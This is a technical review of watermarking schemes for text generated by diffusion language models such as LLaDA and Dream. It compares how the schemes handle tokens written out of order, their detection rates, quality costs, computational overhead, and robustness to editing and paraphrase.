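Writing in blocks is a compromise. The first token of a block has its full left context, and the second has it only if the model filled the first one earlier, which happens half the time in a random order. In general, the context of the j-th token is complete with probability 1/j, until this falls to 1/(k + 1) and stays there. Averaging over the block gives these z-scores for the earlier example of 200 tokens:

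| Block size | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token (left to right) | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 4 tokens | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 8 tokens | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 32 tokens | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Whole text | 5.7 | 2.3 |

Generating text in blocks of four tokens restores about half of the full watermark signal, even for a watermark that needs four preceding tokens. Blocks of 32, a common size, restore very little unless the model also tends to generate tokens from left to right within each block.

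The simple adaptation works less well for infilling. Gloaguen and colleagues removed 200 tokens from the middle of news-style texts and had DreamOn, a version of Dream built for infilling, fill the gap. They used the low-entropy order and a temperature of 0.8, which allowed more choice than in their other tests. The simple green list still performed poorly, while their own scheme worked about as well as it had on ordinary answers.

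### The Gumbel rule

Arabi and colleagues ran the Gumbel rule on LLaDA with one preceding token as context. The rule replaces the sampler's random numbers with keyed ones, but where the preceding token was still masked, the software used ordinary random numbers to draw the new token. The detector caught 15% of 200 watermarked texts, and 13% in a repeat run. The text was almost unaffected, with a perplexity of 4.6 against 4.2 for unmarked text.

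Their explanation, which they call likely but have not proved, is that the sampler first fixes the tokens the model is most confident about. The keyed numbers rarely affect these choices. The arithmetic of the rule supports this. When a token with a probability of 99% wins, it adds about 1.006 to the detector's score on average, barely more than the average of 1 for a token of unmarked text. An unlikely token that wins adds much more, because its keyed number must be close to 1. But LLaDA measures confidence by the probability of the token it has drawn, so the sampler tends to mask such a token again. It therefore delays or discards the draws that would have been the best evidence of the key.

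Raising the temperature tests this explanation, because it gives the model more choice without supplying the missing context. Detection rose from 13% at a temperature of 1 to 48% at 1.2 and 97% at 1.5. Perplexity also rose, from 4.6 to 6.2 and then 20.6, so the text was poor at 1.5, where detection was reliable.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* describes a variant that uses a stored sequence of random numbers and needs no context. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran it on LLaDA at a temperature of 0.5, it also fell far behind their own scheme, even with theirs set to a low strength. They attribute this result to the low temperature. In the same comparison, the ordinary Gumbel rule's detection rate was about 30 percentage points lower than their scheme's with most choices of context.

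### What to expect of SynthID-Text

The experiments described here did not include SynthID-Text, but its design suggests that it would face both problems. When tokens are filled in random order, only one position in five already has the four preceding tokens that SynthID-Text needs. The share rises to 24% in randomly filled blocks of 32 tokens. SynthID-Text also works through the random draw, as the Gumbel rule does, so it can add little evidence where one token is nearly certain.

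Hashing one preceding token instead of four would make missing tokens less of a problem and raise the share of usable positions from a fifth to a half, but it would make the watermark somewhat less secret. The results so far come from masked models. In DiffusionGemma, the share of positions lost would depend on how often the preceding tokens change after the software has hashed them.

### The fixed green list

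A fixed green list depends only on the key, so it works with any unmasking order. With a green share of 0.25 and δ = 5, Arabi and colleagues detected 98% of watermarked texts from LLaDA and all of those from Dream, although the texts had only 128 tokens.

These rates required a strong bias. On LLaDA, where unmarked text had a perplexity of 4.2, the results varied with δ as follows:

| δ | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
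|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 83% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 94% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 6 | 98% | 9.9 |

Watermarking made Dream's output worse than LLaDA's. With δ = 5, 62% of Dream's watermarked texts were repetitive, compared with 20% of its unmarked texts. Arabi and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if more than a fifth of its four-word sequences had already occurred in it. In practice, these texts repeated a phrase or number until they reached the length limit. A constant preference for the same words plausibly makes such loops more likely, though LLaDA rarely produced them.

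Perplexity can hide this damage because repetitive texts lower it. Across all the Dream texts, perplexity was 4.9 with the watermark and 3.5 without it. Excluding repetitive texts, it was 9.1 with the watermark and 3.8 without it. Repetition also made the watermark look stronger, with an average z-score of 14.3 for repetitive texts and 12.2 for the others. A high detection rate for this scheme should therefore be read alongside the number of unusable texts.

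The false-positive rate is also less reliable, because a word has the same colour wherever it appears. Gloaguen and colleagues tried 100 different keys on 10,000 unwatermarked news-style texts of 200 tokens, with a threshold that should have flagged 1% of them. With the worst key, the detector flagged 17%, compared with 1.7% for the worst key when the green list depended on one neighbouring token. An operator can instead set the threshold from a sample of unwatermarked texts, as Arabi and colleagues did, but the false-positive rate then holds only for similar texts.

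GaussMark, another older method, avoids the problem of order by placing the watermark in the model's weights. It adds a little random noise to some weights, and the detector checks whether shifting the weights in the direction of that noise makes a text more likely. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted it to LLaDA and found that it detected fewer watermarked texts than their own scheme at equal perplexity. Detection also takes a lot of computation, because the detector has to run the model on every text it checks.

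### PatternMark

Before large diffusion models arrived, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already addressed the problem of order in *A Watermark for Order-Agnostic Language Models*. They designed PatternMark for smaller models that fill positions in any order. Like the fixed green list, it splits the vocabulary once, but it varies which part it favours.

In the tested version, the key divides the vocabulary into two halves, A and B. Before the model writes anything, the software picks one half at random for the first position and then alternates, for example A, B, A, B, so neither half dominates the text. At each position, it adds δ to the scores of the tokens in the planned half. The plan depends only on the position, so the software can apply it in any order.

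The detector has no information about which half came first. It labels every token A or B and counts the stretches of five tokens in which the labels alternate perfectly. If the tokens of an unmarked text fall into either half at random, each stretch alternates with a probability of 1/16. A text of 200 tokens contains 196 such stretches, so about 12 should alternate by chance. If 80% of the tokens come from the planned half, the expected number is about 64. Because the stretches overlap, they are not independent, and a simple binomial test would be wrong. The detector computes the exact distribution of the count expected by chance, adding one token at a time and keeping track of the count and the most recent labels.

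Chen and colleagues tested the method on two models. ProteinMPNN designs a chain of amino acids to fit a given three-dimensional shape, filling the chain in random order. CMLM translates Romanian into English, predicting many words at once and revising those with low confidence. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives, with δ = 1.5 for proteins and δ = 5 for translations. It also gives quality scores, where higher is better. The protein score (pLDDT) is a structure-prediction program's confidence in its predicted structure, and the translation score (BLEU) measures overlap with a human translation.

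| Scheme | Proteins detected | Protein score | Translations detected | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 85.5 | – | 32.9 |
| Context-hashed green list | 2.7% | 84.3 | 85.0% | 25.6 |
| Fixed green list | 92.1% | 83.6 | 99.2% | 22.2 |
| PatternMark | 100% | 84.0 | 99.8% | 24.2 |

When a position's left neighbour was missing, the software for the context-hashed green list hashed the empty placeholder instead of skipping the position. This favours a list that the detector never uses, so the bias distorts the output without leaving any evidence of the watermark. On proteins, the detection rate was barely above the 1% expected for unmarked sequences.

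PatternMark had the best detection in both tasks, but strong detection greatly reduced translation quality. With δ = 3, the translation score stayed close to that of unmarked text, at 31.7, but the detector caught only 65.7% of translations. The translations were short, about 50 to 100 tokens, and the source sentence already determines most of their words.

Chen and colleagues also argued that the distortion-free watermarks of the time could not work unless tokens were generated in a fixed order. These watermarks need fresh random numbers at each position and usually get them by hashing the preceding tokens, which a diffusion model may not have generated yet. Chen and colleagues thought that drawing several tokens at once was another obstacle. The scheme with a stored sequence of random numbers avoids the problem of missing tokens, as its run on LLaDA showed, so low entropy may be the harder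 problem.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared their own version of the context-hashed green list with PatternMark and the fixed green list on LLaDA. At the same perplexity, their scheme detected more watermarked texts than either, and the difference was largest when the watermark was weak. They suggest this is because the two older schemes use only the probabilities at the position being filled. A watermark can also use the model's predictions for the surrounding masked tokens.

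## How can a green-list watermark be rebuilt for text written in any order?

A green list can work in any order if the software treats it as a rule about pairs of neighbouring tokens. With one token of context, the detector checks whether each token is green given the one before it, whichever the model wrote first. If the model wrote the left token first, the software can steer the right one as usual. If it wrote the right token first, the software can steer the left one towards tokens that make the right one green. While both are still masked, the software can use the model's predictions for one to help choose the other.

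Three groups published watermarks based on this idea between September 2025 and January 2026. In the groups' own tests, the schemes each made nearly all texts of 200 to 300 tokens detectable. They handle a missing neighbour differently, which affects how much computation they need and which sampling settings they can use.

### Averaging over the possible neighbours

Gloaguen and colleagues start from what the detector measures, which is the share of green tokens in the finished text. They look for the token probabilities that would make this share as large as possible without moving too far from the model's own. If p_t stands for the model's probabilities at position t and q_t for the changed ones, the task is to

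maximise the expected green share of a text drawn from q, subject to KL(q_t, p_t) ≤ ε at every position.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The operator chooses the limit ε. The solution has the form

q_t(v) ∝ p_t(v) × exp(δ_t α_t(v)),

where ∝ means that the software divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The number α_t(v) measures how many more green tokens the text should contain if token v stands at position t. The exponential comes from balancing gains against costs. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one token to another can't gain more green tokens than the extra divergence is worth. This holds when ln(q/p) rises in proportion to α, and δ is the rate of exchange between the two. In terms of logits, the software adds δα to each token,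 whereas the original green list adds δ to green tokens and nothing to red ones.

If the context is the one preceding token, α is the sum of two probabilities:

- **Expectation boost.** This is the probability that v will be green, averaged over the tokens that might appear to its left.
- **Predictive bias.** This is the probability that the token to the right will be green if v stands here.

Once the left neighbour is in place, the expectation boost is either 1 or 0, so the software adds either the usual δ or nothing. An autoregressive model makes no prediction for the token to the right of the one it is writing, so only the expectation boost remains. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that, in this case, their method is exactly the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

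The formula is circular because α depends on the neighbours' changed probabilities, which depend on α. The software can start from the model's own probabilities and repeat the calculation until the values converge, but one round worked almost as well as several.

In practice, Gloaguen and colleagues also set δ directly instead of deriving it from ε, because enforcing the divergence limit gave much worse detection at the same perplexity. They explain this with an example of two equally good tokens, one green and one red. Always choosing the green one would not harm the text, but raising its probability from 50% to 100% is a large divergence, so the limit rules it out. The divergence is useful for deriving the form of the watermark, but it is a poor measure of text quality.

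### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text has two positions. The key makes "grey" green after "old", "stone" green after "grey", and "old" green after "stone". Both positions are masked, and δ is 2.

| Word | Model, first position | α | Watermarked | Model, second position | α | Watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 50% | 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 0.1 | 5% |
| grey | 40% | 0.7 | 65% | 20% | 0.5 | 24% |
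| stone | 10% | 0.1 | 5% | 70% | 0.4 | 70% |

At the first position, "grey" has an α of 0.7 because the model gives "stone" a 70% probability of coming next, and "stone" would be green after "grey". The weight of "grey" is therefore 0.4 × e^1.4, or about 1.62. The weights of "old" and "stone" are 0.75 and 0.12, so the probability of "grey" rises to 1.62 / 2.49, or 65%. This increase comes from the predictive bias, since the first position has no left neighbour. At the second position, only the expectation boost applies. "Grey" would be green after "old", which has a 50% probability at the first position, and "stone" would be green after "grey", which has a 40% probability there.

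After the software has drawn one of the words, it knows that word and can apply the full bias to the other. If the model's remaining predictions stay the same, the second word turns out green with these probabilities:

| Order of writing | No watermark | Green list only when the left word is known | Gloaguen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left word first | 39% | 75% | 83% |
| Right word first | 39% | 39% | 82% |
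| Both in one pass | 39% | 39% | 53% |

The simple adaptation has no effect unless the model writes the left word first. With the new rule, the order hardly matters as long as the model writes the words one after the other. When it draws both in the same pass, each draw can use only the predictions for the other word, and the watermark is weaker.

### Detection on LLaDA and Dream

The main experiment used the same 600 prompts, temperature and random order as the test of the simple adaptation. The prompts came from WaterBench, a collection of tasks for evaluating watermarks, and were split equally among general questions, finance questions and everyday instructions. LLaDA and Dream wrote answers of 150 to 300 tokens, with as many passes as tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues discarded answers that were too short or in which one repeated pair of tokens made up more than half of the text. They report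 that the watermark did not make repetition more common.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99% of the watermarked answers from both models, whether the context was one preceding token, two preceding tokens or one token on each side. The simple adaptation had caught between 49% and 83%. At similar quality, the new watermark was as easy to detect in about 50 tokens as the simple one was in about 350.

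For wider contexts, the software must compute the probability of each context hash from the predictions for several tokens. Checking every combination would take too long, so the hash depends only on the sum of the token numbers or the smallest number after a keyed shuffle. The probabilities for both are quick to compute, and neither had a clear advantage in detection. With two context tokens, each token also influences more of its neighbours, so the software divides δ by the number of context tokens. The recommended setting of 5 for two-token contexts therefore gives an actual bias of 2.5.

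Filling both positions in one pass weakens the watermark in the two-word example, but on LLaDA, detection improved with fewer passes. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to their derivation's assumption that the software draws the whole text at once. Another likely reason is that with fewer passes, the model makes more of its choices while much of the text is still missing. Its predictions are then less certain, so a watermark can influence its choices more easily. Fewer passes also make the writing worse, so an operator would not choose them just to improve detection.

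### Is the effect on quality minimal?

The paper's abstract describes the watermark as having "minimal quality impact". The paper reports three measures of quality: the text's log perplexity under another language model, Qwen2.5-32B; a score out of 10 from GPT-4o as judge; and average accuracy on six standard tests.

| Model and context | Log perplexity | Judge's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
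| LLaDA, unmarked | 1.56 | 8.95 | 59.4% |
| LLaDA, one token before | 1.90 | 8.43 | 56.0% |
| LLaDA, two tokens before | 1.80 | 8.59 | 54.5% |
| LLaDA, one token on each side | 1.80 | 8.60 | 53.7% |
| Dream, unmarked | 1.94 | 8.45 | 50.4% |
| Dream, one token before | 2.32 | 7.76 | 50.1% |
| Dream, two tokens before | 2.15 | 7.90 | 47.6% |
| Dream, one token on each side | 2.18 | 7.85 | 47.0% |

Perplexity rose by about 40%, from 4.8 to 6.7, though the change looks smaller in logarithms (1.56 to 1.90). On Dream it rose by about 46%.

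The accuracy averages also hide large differences between tests. With one token of context, LLaDA's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 65.0% to 55.1%, while its score on short programming tasks hardly changed. With the two wider contexts, the programming score fell from 23.8% to about 16%. Dream kept almost all of its accuracy with one token of context, but with the wider contexts its score on school mathematics problems fell from 38.1% to about 24%.

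Given these numbers, "minimal" is too strong for LLaDA. For Dream with a one-token context, the word fits the effect on accuracy but not the effect on fluency. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that some combinations of model and settings may cause a non-negligible drop in accuracy.

The accuracy tests ran at a temperature of 0.1, so they may overstate the loss at 0.5, the temperature used for the detection tests. But accuracy also fell when the order was not random. When LLaDA filled low-entropy positions first, it needed only δ = 3 for detection close to 100%, but its MMLU score still fell from 65.3% to 55.8%.

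One published sample shows how hard such damage is to spot by eye, because the answers with and without the watermark both read smoothly and are both badly wrong. Asked about Julius Caesar and Cleopatra, LLaDA with the watermark wrote that Cleopatra came to tutor Caesar and that Mark Antony later assassinated her. Without the watermark, it dated their romance to the year after Caesar's death and called Antony her brother.

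The watermark harmed the text least in infilling. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with DreamOn, which can lengthen or shorten a gap as it writes by producing special tokens that add or delete a position. They kept 100 tokens of the original text on each side of the gap and ran the model at a higher temperature. The watermark again reached 99% detection, with almost no change in perplexity.

The infilled sequences averaged 205 tokens, about the length of the gap, so the detector apparently received only the new text. Someone who checks a whole document would also count the original author's tokens. Including 200 of those would leave the surplus of green tokens about the same but increase the random variation, which would lower the z-score by about 30%.

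### Guessing the neighbour

Wu and colleagues published DMark shortly after the first version of Gloaguen and colleagues' paper, and each group describes its scheme as the first designed for diffusion language models. DMark uses the same pairs of neighbours but commits to a single guess instead of averaging. Wu and colleagues built it up in stages and tested each one with the same models and settings as the simple adaptation. The detection rates at 1% false positives, with δ = 2, were:

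| Version | What the software does | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adaptation | Uses the left neighbour if it is in place | 49.6–71.2% |
| Predictive | Also guesses a missing left neighbour | 54.2–79.3% |
| Bidirectional | Uses whichever neighbours are in place | 74.2–88.0% |
| Predictive-bidirectional | Uses both neighbours and guesses any that are missing | 92.0–99.5% |

Guessing the left neighbour helped only a little because the guess is often wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of two masked tokens before "network". The model may at first give "the" the highest probability for the first gap, so the software uses the green list for "the" when it chooses "neural" for the second. If the first gap is then filled with "deep", the detector checks "neural" against the list for "deep" instead.

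The bidirectional version needs no guesses. When a token's right neighbour is already in place, the software uses a backward green list, which contains all the tokens after which that neighbour would be green. The model in these tests wrote one token per pass, so one token in every neighbouring pair was written second, and the software could always steer it to fit the first, whether the first was on its left or its right.

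The combined version adds another chance to make each pair green. Whichever token of the pair is written first is biased towards values that would make the pair green if the missing neighbour took its most likely value. The neighbour is later biased towards values that make the pair green with the token already there. If a candidate token would form green pairs with both of its neighbours, its logit rises by 2δ.

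In the three-word example, DMark would treat the first word as "old", the most likely choice, and add the whole bias to "grey" at the second position. The probability of "stone" would fall from 70% to 31%, although "old" has only a 50% chance of being correct. Averaging spreads the bias over "grey" and "stone" and leaves "stone" at 70%. When one neighbouring word has nearly all the probability, the two methods give almost the same result.

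The best version of DMark still lost some detections at a stricter threshold. At 0.5% false positives, it caught 80% of LLaDA's text continuations, against 92.0% and 96.8% at the 1% threshold for the two versions of the model. Its answers to questions held up better, with at least 95.8% detected. Raising δ improved detection at a considerable cost in fluency, as these results for one version of LLaDA show:

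| δ | Continuations detected | Perplexity | Answers detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6% | 2.9 | 41.8% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 92.0% | 4.0 | 99.2% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 7.6 | 100% | 15.2 |

Wu and colleagues recommend δ = 2 and describe δ = 5 as impractical. They measured quality with a different reference model from Gloaguen and colleagues, so the two sets of perplexities are not comparable. They also did not test the accuracy of the models' answers, where LLaDA had its largest losses.

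### Ignoring a missing neighbour

Backward green lists are expensive to compute. A forward list takes one hash of the left neighbour, but a backward list requires checking every token in the vocabulary to see whether it would make the right neighbour green. Raban, Fetaya and Chechik (2026), in *LR-DWM*, avoid this by giving each direction its own key. The software does the following at each position:

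1. If the left neighbour is in place, hash it with the left key to get a green list that holds half the vocabulary, and add δ to the logits of those tokens.
2. If the right neighbour is in place, hash it with the right key to get another list of the same size, and add δ to the logits of those tokens.
3. Choose a token from the changed logits.

If a neighbour is missing, the software leaves out that neighbour's list and makes no prediction. The detector checks every token against both of its neighbours. A token scores +1 if it is on both lists, 0 if it is on one and −1 if it is on neither. Unmarked text has an average score of 0 and a variance of 1/2 per token if the checks are independent. Neighbouring scores share tokens and may not be quite independent, so Raban and colleagues estimate the variance from human-written text. They checked the threshold for 1% false positives on 10,000 human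 texts of 400 tokens.

This design weakens the statistical test. Each pair of neighbours is checked twice, once with each key, but only the token written second could be chosen based on the other, so one of the two checks adds noise and no signal. Suppose the watermark makes 70% of steered tokens green in a text of 200 tokens. A backward list gives 200 checks with an expected surplus of 40 and a standard deviation of about 7.1, for a z-score of 5.7. Separate keys give the same surplus over 400 checks, with a standard deviation of 10, so the z-score is only 4.0.

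Raban and colleagues did not find this disadvantage when they adjusted the strength of each scheme on LLaDA to reach the same detection rate and compared perplexities. At 99% detection, perplexity was 3.32 for LR-DWM and 3.28 for DMark. However, the stated error was about 0.6 for each, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Temperature zero

In the same comparison, Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme had a perplexity of 6.14, but much of the gap between it and the other two schemes, DMark and LR-DWM, probably comes from how LLaDA chose its tokens. It always took the most likely token for those two schemes but sampled for Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme. In Gloaguen and colleagues' own experiment, which used the same prompts and reference model, unmarked text generated in random order at a temperature of 0.5 had a perplexity of about 4.8, which is already higher than that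 of the watermarked text from DMark and LR-DWM.

Raban and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the averaging scheme, because it requires a setting in which the underlying model writes worse. The two groups disagree about the normal settings. Raban and colleagues say the recommended configuration for LLaDA is to take the most likely token, while Gloaguen and colleagues say both models are designed for a temperature of 0.5.

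Gloaguen and colleagues agree that their watermark can't work at a temperature of zero. Their formula multiplies the tokens' probabilities after the software applies the temperature. At zero, one token has all the probability, so multiplying the others' probabilities by any factor leaves them at zero.

DMark and LR-DWM add their bias to the logits before the software picks the highest one, so the key still affects which token is chosen even though the choice is no longer random. With δ = 2, a green token beats the most likely token, if that token is red, when the green token's original probability is more than 1/7.4 of the red token's. If the red token has 60%, the green token needs a little over 8%. When a token is green according to both neighbours, 1/55 of the red token's probability is enough.

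The averaging idea seems to allow the same change. The software could calculate α from the model's predictions at an ordinary temperature, add δα to the logits and then choose the token with the highest result. That would mean the dependence on temperature comes from one step of the implementation rather than from the use of expected neighbours.

Low temperatures caused problems for every scheme on Dream. Raban and colleagues ran LR-DWM and DMark at a temperature of 0.2 and had to discard a large share of the texts for repetition or length. The scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues did not produce stable text with these settings, so Raban and colleagues tested it with its recommended ones. The curves for Dream therefore reflect differences in samplers as well as watermarks.

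### The developers' tests with edited text

All three groups edited watermarked texts at random and counted how many remained detectable at 1% false positives. Gloaguen and colleagues found strong detection on LLaDA until about 30% of the words in a text of roughly 300 tokens had been deleted or replaced. The other two groups report these rates:

| Edit | DMark, δ = 2 | LR-DWM, δ = 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
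| 10% deleted | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| 20% deleted | 88.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% replaced | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 20% replaced | 83.6% | 95.3% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | not tested | 55.6% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2–72.6% | 15.8% |

The tests of LR-DWM used a stronger bias and longer texts, so its advantage in the first four rows doesn't show that its design is more robust. The detection rates after paraphrasing also come from tests with different rewriting models. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, which left 51.2% of texts detectable, and DIPPER, a paraphrasing model set to make fairly light changes, which left 72.6%. Raban and colleagues used a small Qwen model. Paraphrasing and back-translation also weakened detection of Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark, but detection recovered as the texts got longer.

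Gloaguen and colleagues also used the language model BERT to replace words with alternatives that suit the context. Their watermark survived this much better than random replacement. They argue that this is a side effect of averaging over all the likely neighbours, because a plausible replacement is often one of them.

The results for LR-DWM cast doubt on this explanation. That scheme does no averaging, yet 98.5% of its texts remained detectable after 30% context-aware replacement, compared with 86.8% after random replacement. Both research groups used the same toolkit for their edits. Raban and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the toolkit, which can replace only words it has synonyms for, so it changes fewer words than the stated percentage. Averaging may still help, but these tests don't separate its effect from the toolkit's.

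Independent tests of these watermarks are part of the wider question of editing and forgery, as is Arabi and colleagues' later scheme based on token pairs.

### Memory, speed and order

DMark stores the colour of every possible pair of tokens in a table, so the software can look up backward lists instead of computing them. Each row contains one token's forward list, and each column contains one token's backward list. The table grows with the square of the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens it has 10 billion entries, which take 1.25 GB at one bit each or 10 GB at one byte each. For DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,000, it would take about 8.6 GB or 69 GB. Raban and colleagues found that DMark nearly doubled the peak memory needed to run the model on an H100 chip.

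The averaging scheme requires extra computation, which Gloaguen and colleagues limit by considering only the 50 most likely tokens at each position. They found almost no loss with as few as 10. Their general-purpose software added 9 milliseconds per token on LLaDA, or 2.7 seconds for a 300-token answer. Each pass fixed one token in this test, so the watermark also added 9 milliseconds per pass. If a faster model fixed 20 tokens per pass with the same delay per pass, the watermark would add about 0.45 milliseconds per token. That would still be a large increase for a model such as DiffusionGemma, which takes only about 0.7 milliseconds to write a token.

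A second version of their software ran about as fast as the simple adaptation because it calculated the watermark only for the positions about to be filled. It relies on a random order, which lets it select those positions before choosing any tokens. Raban and colleagues found that the averaging scheme took longer to run than LR-DWM, which stayed close to the unmarked model in both time and memory.

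| | Gloaguen and colleagues | DMark | LR-DWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing neighbour | Averages over likely tokens | Guesses the likeliest token | Ignores it |
| Main cost | Calculation in each pass | Table of all token pairs | Unsteered checks add noise |
| Temperature zero | Not as published | Works | Works |
| Detector | Ordinary green-list test | Ordinary green-list test | Separate test with two keys |

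The schemes also differ when the model fills several positions at once. LR-DWM can't steer a pair of tokens chosen in the same pass, because neither is in place when the other is chosen. Averaging and guessing still bias such pairs to some extent. LR-DWM's main results come from runs with one pass per token, so they don't show how much the watermark would weaken at the faster speeds that make diffusion models attractive.

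None of the three schemes requires the unmasking order at detection, and all can handle a model that sometimes writes from left to right. In that mode, the schemes of Gloaguen and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues can use the original green-list rule with the same key and detector. LR-DWM would bias each token using only its left neighbour, and each pair of neighbouring tokens would still provide one useful check for detection.

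Models that revise their text are harder to watermark. DiffusionGemma may replace a token after the software has chosen its neighbours to match it, and none of the three groups tested such a model. The software would have to reapply the bias in every pass, including the last, when the model gives one candidate nearly all the probability at most positions. A moderate bias would change few tokens in that pass.

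## Can the mark sit in the randomness, the order of writing or the passage as a whole?

Software can watermark a diffusion model's text by tying its random numbers to each token's position, using the key to decide which position to fill next, or steering a total computed over the whole passage. These are alternatives to favouring tokens because of their neighbours. In tests on LLaDA and Dream, keyed random numbers and a keyed order each made most texts detectable, but both affected the writing. The whole-passage schemes are newer, and one has not yet been tested.

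### Random numbers tied to position

When the Gumbel rule seeded its random numbers with the preceding token, it left little trace in LLaDA's text. In *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Bagchi and colleagues seed the random numbers with only the token's position, which stays the same whatever order the model writes in. In each pass, the software generates these numbers for every position, applies the Gumbel rule to the model's probabilities and masks the least confident tokens again as usual.

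The detector averages the usual Gumbel score over the tokens, so unmarked text should score about 1. Bagchi and colleagues flag anything above 1.19. For the prompt "Write a short story about a cat", an unmarked story scored 1.07 and a watermarked one 1.43.

Deleting the first few tokens would shift every later token to a position with the wrong numbers. To limit this damage, the software uses only m sets of numbers and repeats them in order every m positions. The detector then tries all m shifts and keeps the best score. If m is 10 and someone cuts the first three tokens, one of the ten shifts restores the match. A cut in the middle is harder to repair because the text before it and the text after it need different shifts.

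Each shift adds another chance of a false positive. If the numbers are independent, an unmarked text of 300 tokens exceeds 1.19 about once in 1,000 tries at a single shift, so trying ten shifts could raise the rate to about 1%. Bagchi and colleagues prove that the rate falls exponentially with length, but they assume all the numbers are independent. With m = 10, a text of 300 tokens uses each set 30 times, and a common word such as "the" gets the same number every time it is paired with the same set. This repetition is a milder form of the problem that makes a fixed green list's false-positive rate unreliable.

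The main test used 1,000 WaterBench prompts. The green list was also seeded by position, and the software applied it only during the early passes. GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

| Method | Watermarked texts detected | Unmarked texts passed | Judge's score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 8.33 | 10.4 |
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 4 | 80.6% | 97.2% | 8.15 | 12.2 |
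| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 8 | 94.0% | 97.2% | 8.04 | 10.5 |
| Green list, γ = 0.1, δ = 8 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 7.22 | 9.9 |
| Gumbel rule | 96.0% | 97.7% | 7.60 | 10.7 |

The Gumbel rule needed no tuning beyond the threshold. But the green list in the third row detected nearly as many texts and worsened the judge's score by less than half as much, even though it biases the model and the Gumbel rule is supposed to be distortion-free.

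### Why a distortion-free watermark lowered quality

Perplexity hardly changed under the Gumbel rule, so the sentences were probably about as fluent as before. Consistency, which covers abrupt changes of topic and incoherent thoughts, dropped the most, from 8.95 to 7.85.

The proof establishes only the weak form of the guarantee, which covers a single draw. *BiMark* (2025), a watermark for autoregressive models, extends the guarantee beyond one draw by never reusing a context as a seed, which keeps the random inputs independent. Seeding by position breaks that independence in several ways.

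Numbers repeat within a text, after every m positions. Bagchi and colleagues assume in their proof that this has a negligible effect, but their own figures show that it matters. They varied m on 500 prompts and deleted a random stretch from the start of each text. The judge gave unmarked texts 7.09 on average and watermarked texts these scores:

| m | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
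| Judge's score | 5.96 | 6.33 | 6.48 | 6.74 | 6.79 |

A longer period improved quality without visibly reducing detection, which stayed between 96% and 99%. A gap of 0.3 points remained at m = 10.

The random numbers also repeat from one pass to the next, because the seed does not depend on the pass. Suppose a position has two candidates, A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. The software draws one, masks the position again if it drew the less likely B, and keeps whatever it draws the second time. With fresh random numbers, B survives only if it is drawn twice, which happens 9% of the time. With the same numbers and unchanged probabilities, the second draw always repeats the first, so B ends up in 30% of texts. Averaged over keys, each draw has exactly the right probabilities, but the finished text does not. Remasking is meant to replace doubtful tokens, and repeated numbers make it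 less effective. In practice the model's predictions change between passes, so the effect will be smaller than in this example.

Finally, a provider with one key never averages over keys. If the numbers for a position make a common word less likely, they do so in every answer, and sampling more prompts does not average this out. The experiments do not separate the three effects, though the results for m show that repetition within the text accounts for part of the loss.

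### Correlating the numbers of nearby positions

Li and He (2026), in *SAC-Copula*, suspect another cause. A diffusion model refines neighbouring positions together, and independent random numbers may push them towards words that do not fit each other. Their software therefore makes a token's number at one position resemble its number at the next:

1. For every position and token, generate two independent normal random numbers from the key.
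2. Replace the first with a weighted average over 39 neighbouring positions, rescaled so that its variance is 1. Adjacent positions now have nearly the same average.
3. Add 0.6 times this average to 0.8 times the second number. The correlation between adjacent positions is then about 0.36.
4. Convert the result to a Gumbel random number with the same percentile, add it to the token's logit, and pick the token with the highest total.

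A copula links random variables without changing their individual distributions, so each number taken alone still follows the Gumbel distribution and the guarantee for a single draw still holds. Li and He state that this does not preserve the distribution of the whole text. They also reuse the same numbers in every pass, so the problem with remasking remains.

They compared correlated and independent numbers, keeping all other settings the same. ELI5 is a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations, and C4 is a collection of web text. A "failed" text is one that has a perplexity above 100 on LLaDA, or that meets a broader test for collapsed output on Dream.

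| Model and prompts | Numbers | Detected at 1% false positives | Failed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, ELI5 | independent | 81.5% | 3.5% |
| LLaDA, ELI5 | correlated | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Dream, ELI5 | independent | 100% | 24.5% |
| Dream, ELI5 | correlated | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA, C4 | independent | 41.5% | 10.5% |
| LLaDA, C4 | correlated | 67.0% | 3.0% |

On LLaDA with ELI5, failures fell from seven to two out of 200 texts, which could be chance. The drop on Dream is too large to be chance. The typical text improved very little. Median perplexity on LLaDA was 8.4 with independent numbers, 8.3 with correlated ones and 6.4 without a watermark. The main benefit is therefore that fewer texts go badly wrong.

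It is less clear why the correlation helps, since it links the same word at adjacent positions and good writing seldom repeats a word immediately. One possibility is that a word that could go in either of two adjacent positions keeps its advantage when the model shifts the phrase by one. Too much correlation does harm. Removing the independent part entirely increased repetition, reduced variety and lowered detection to 83%.

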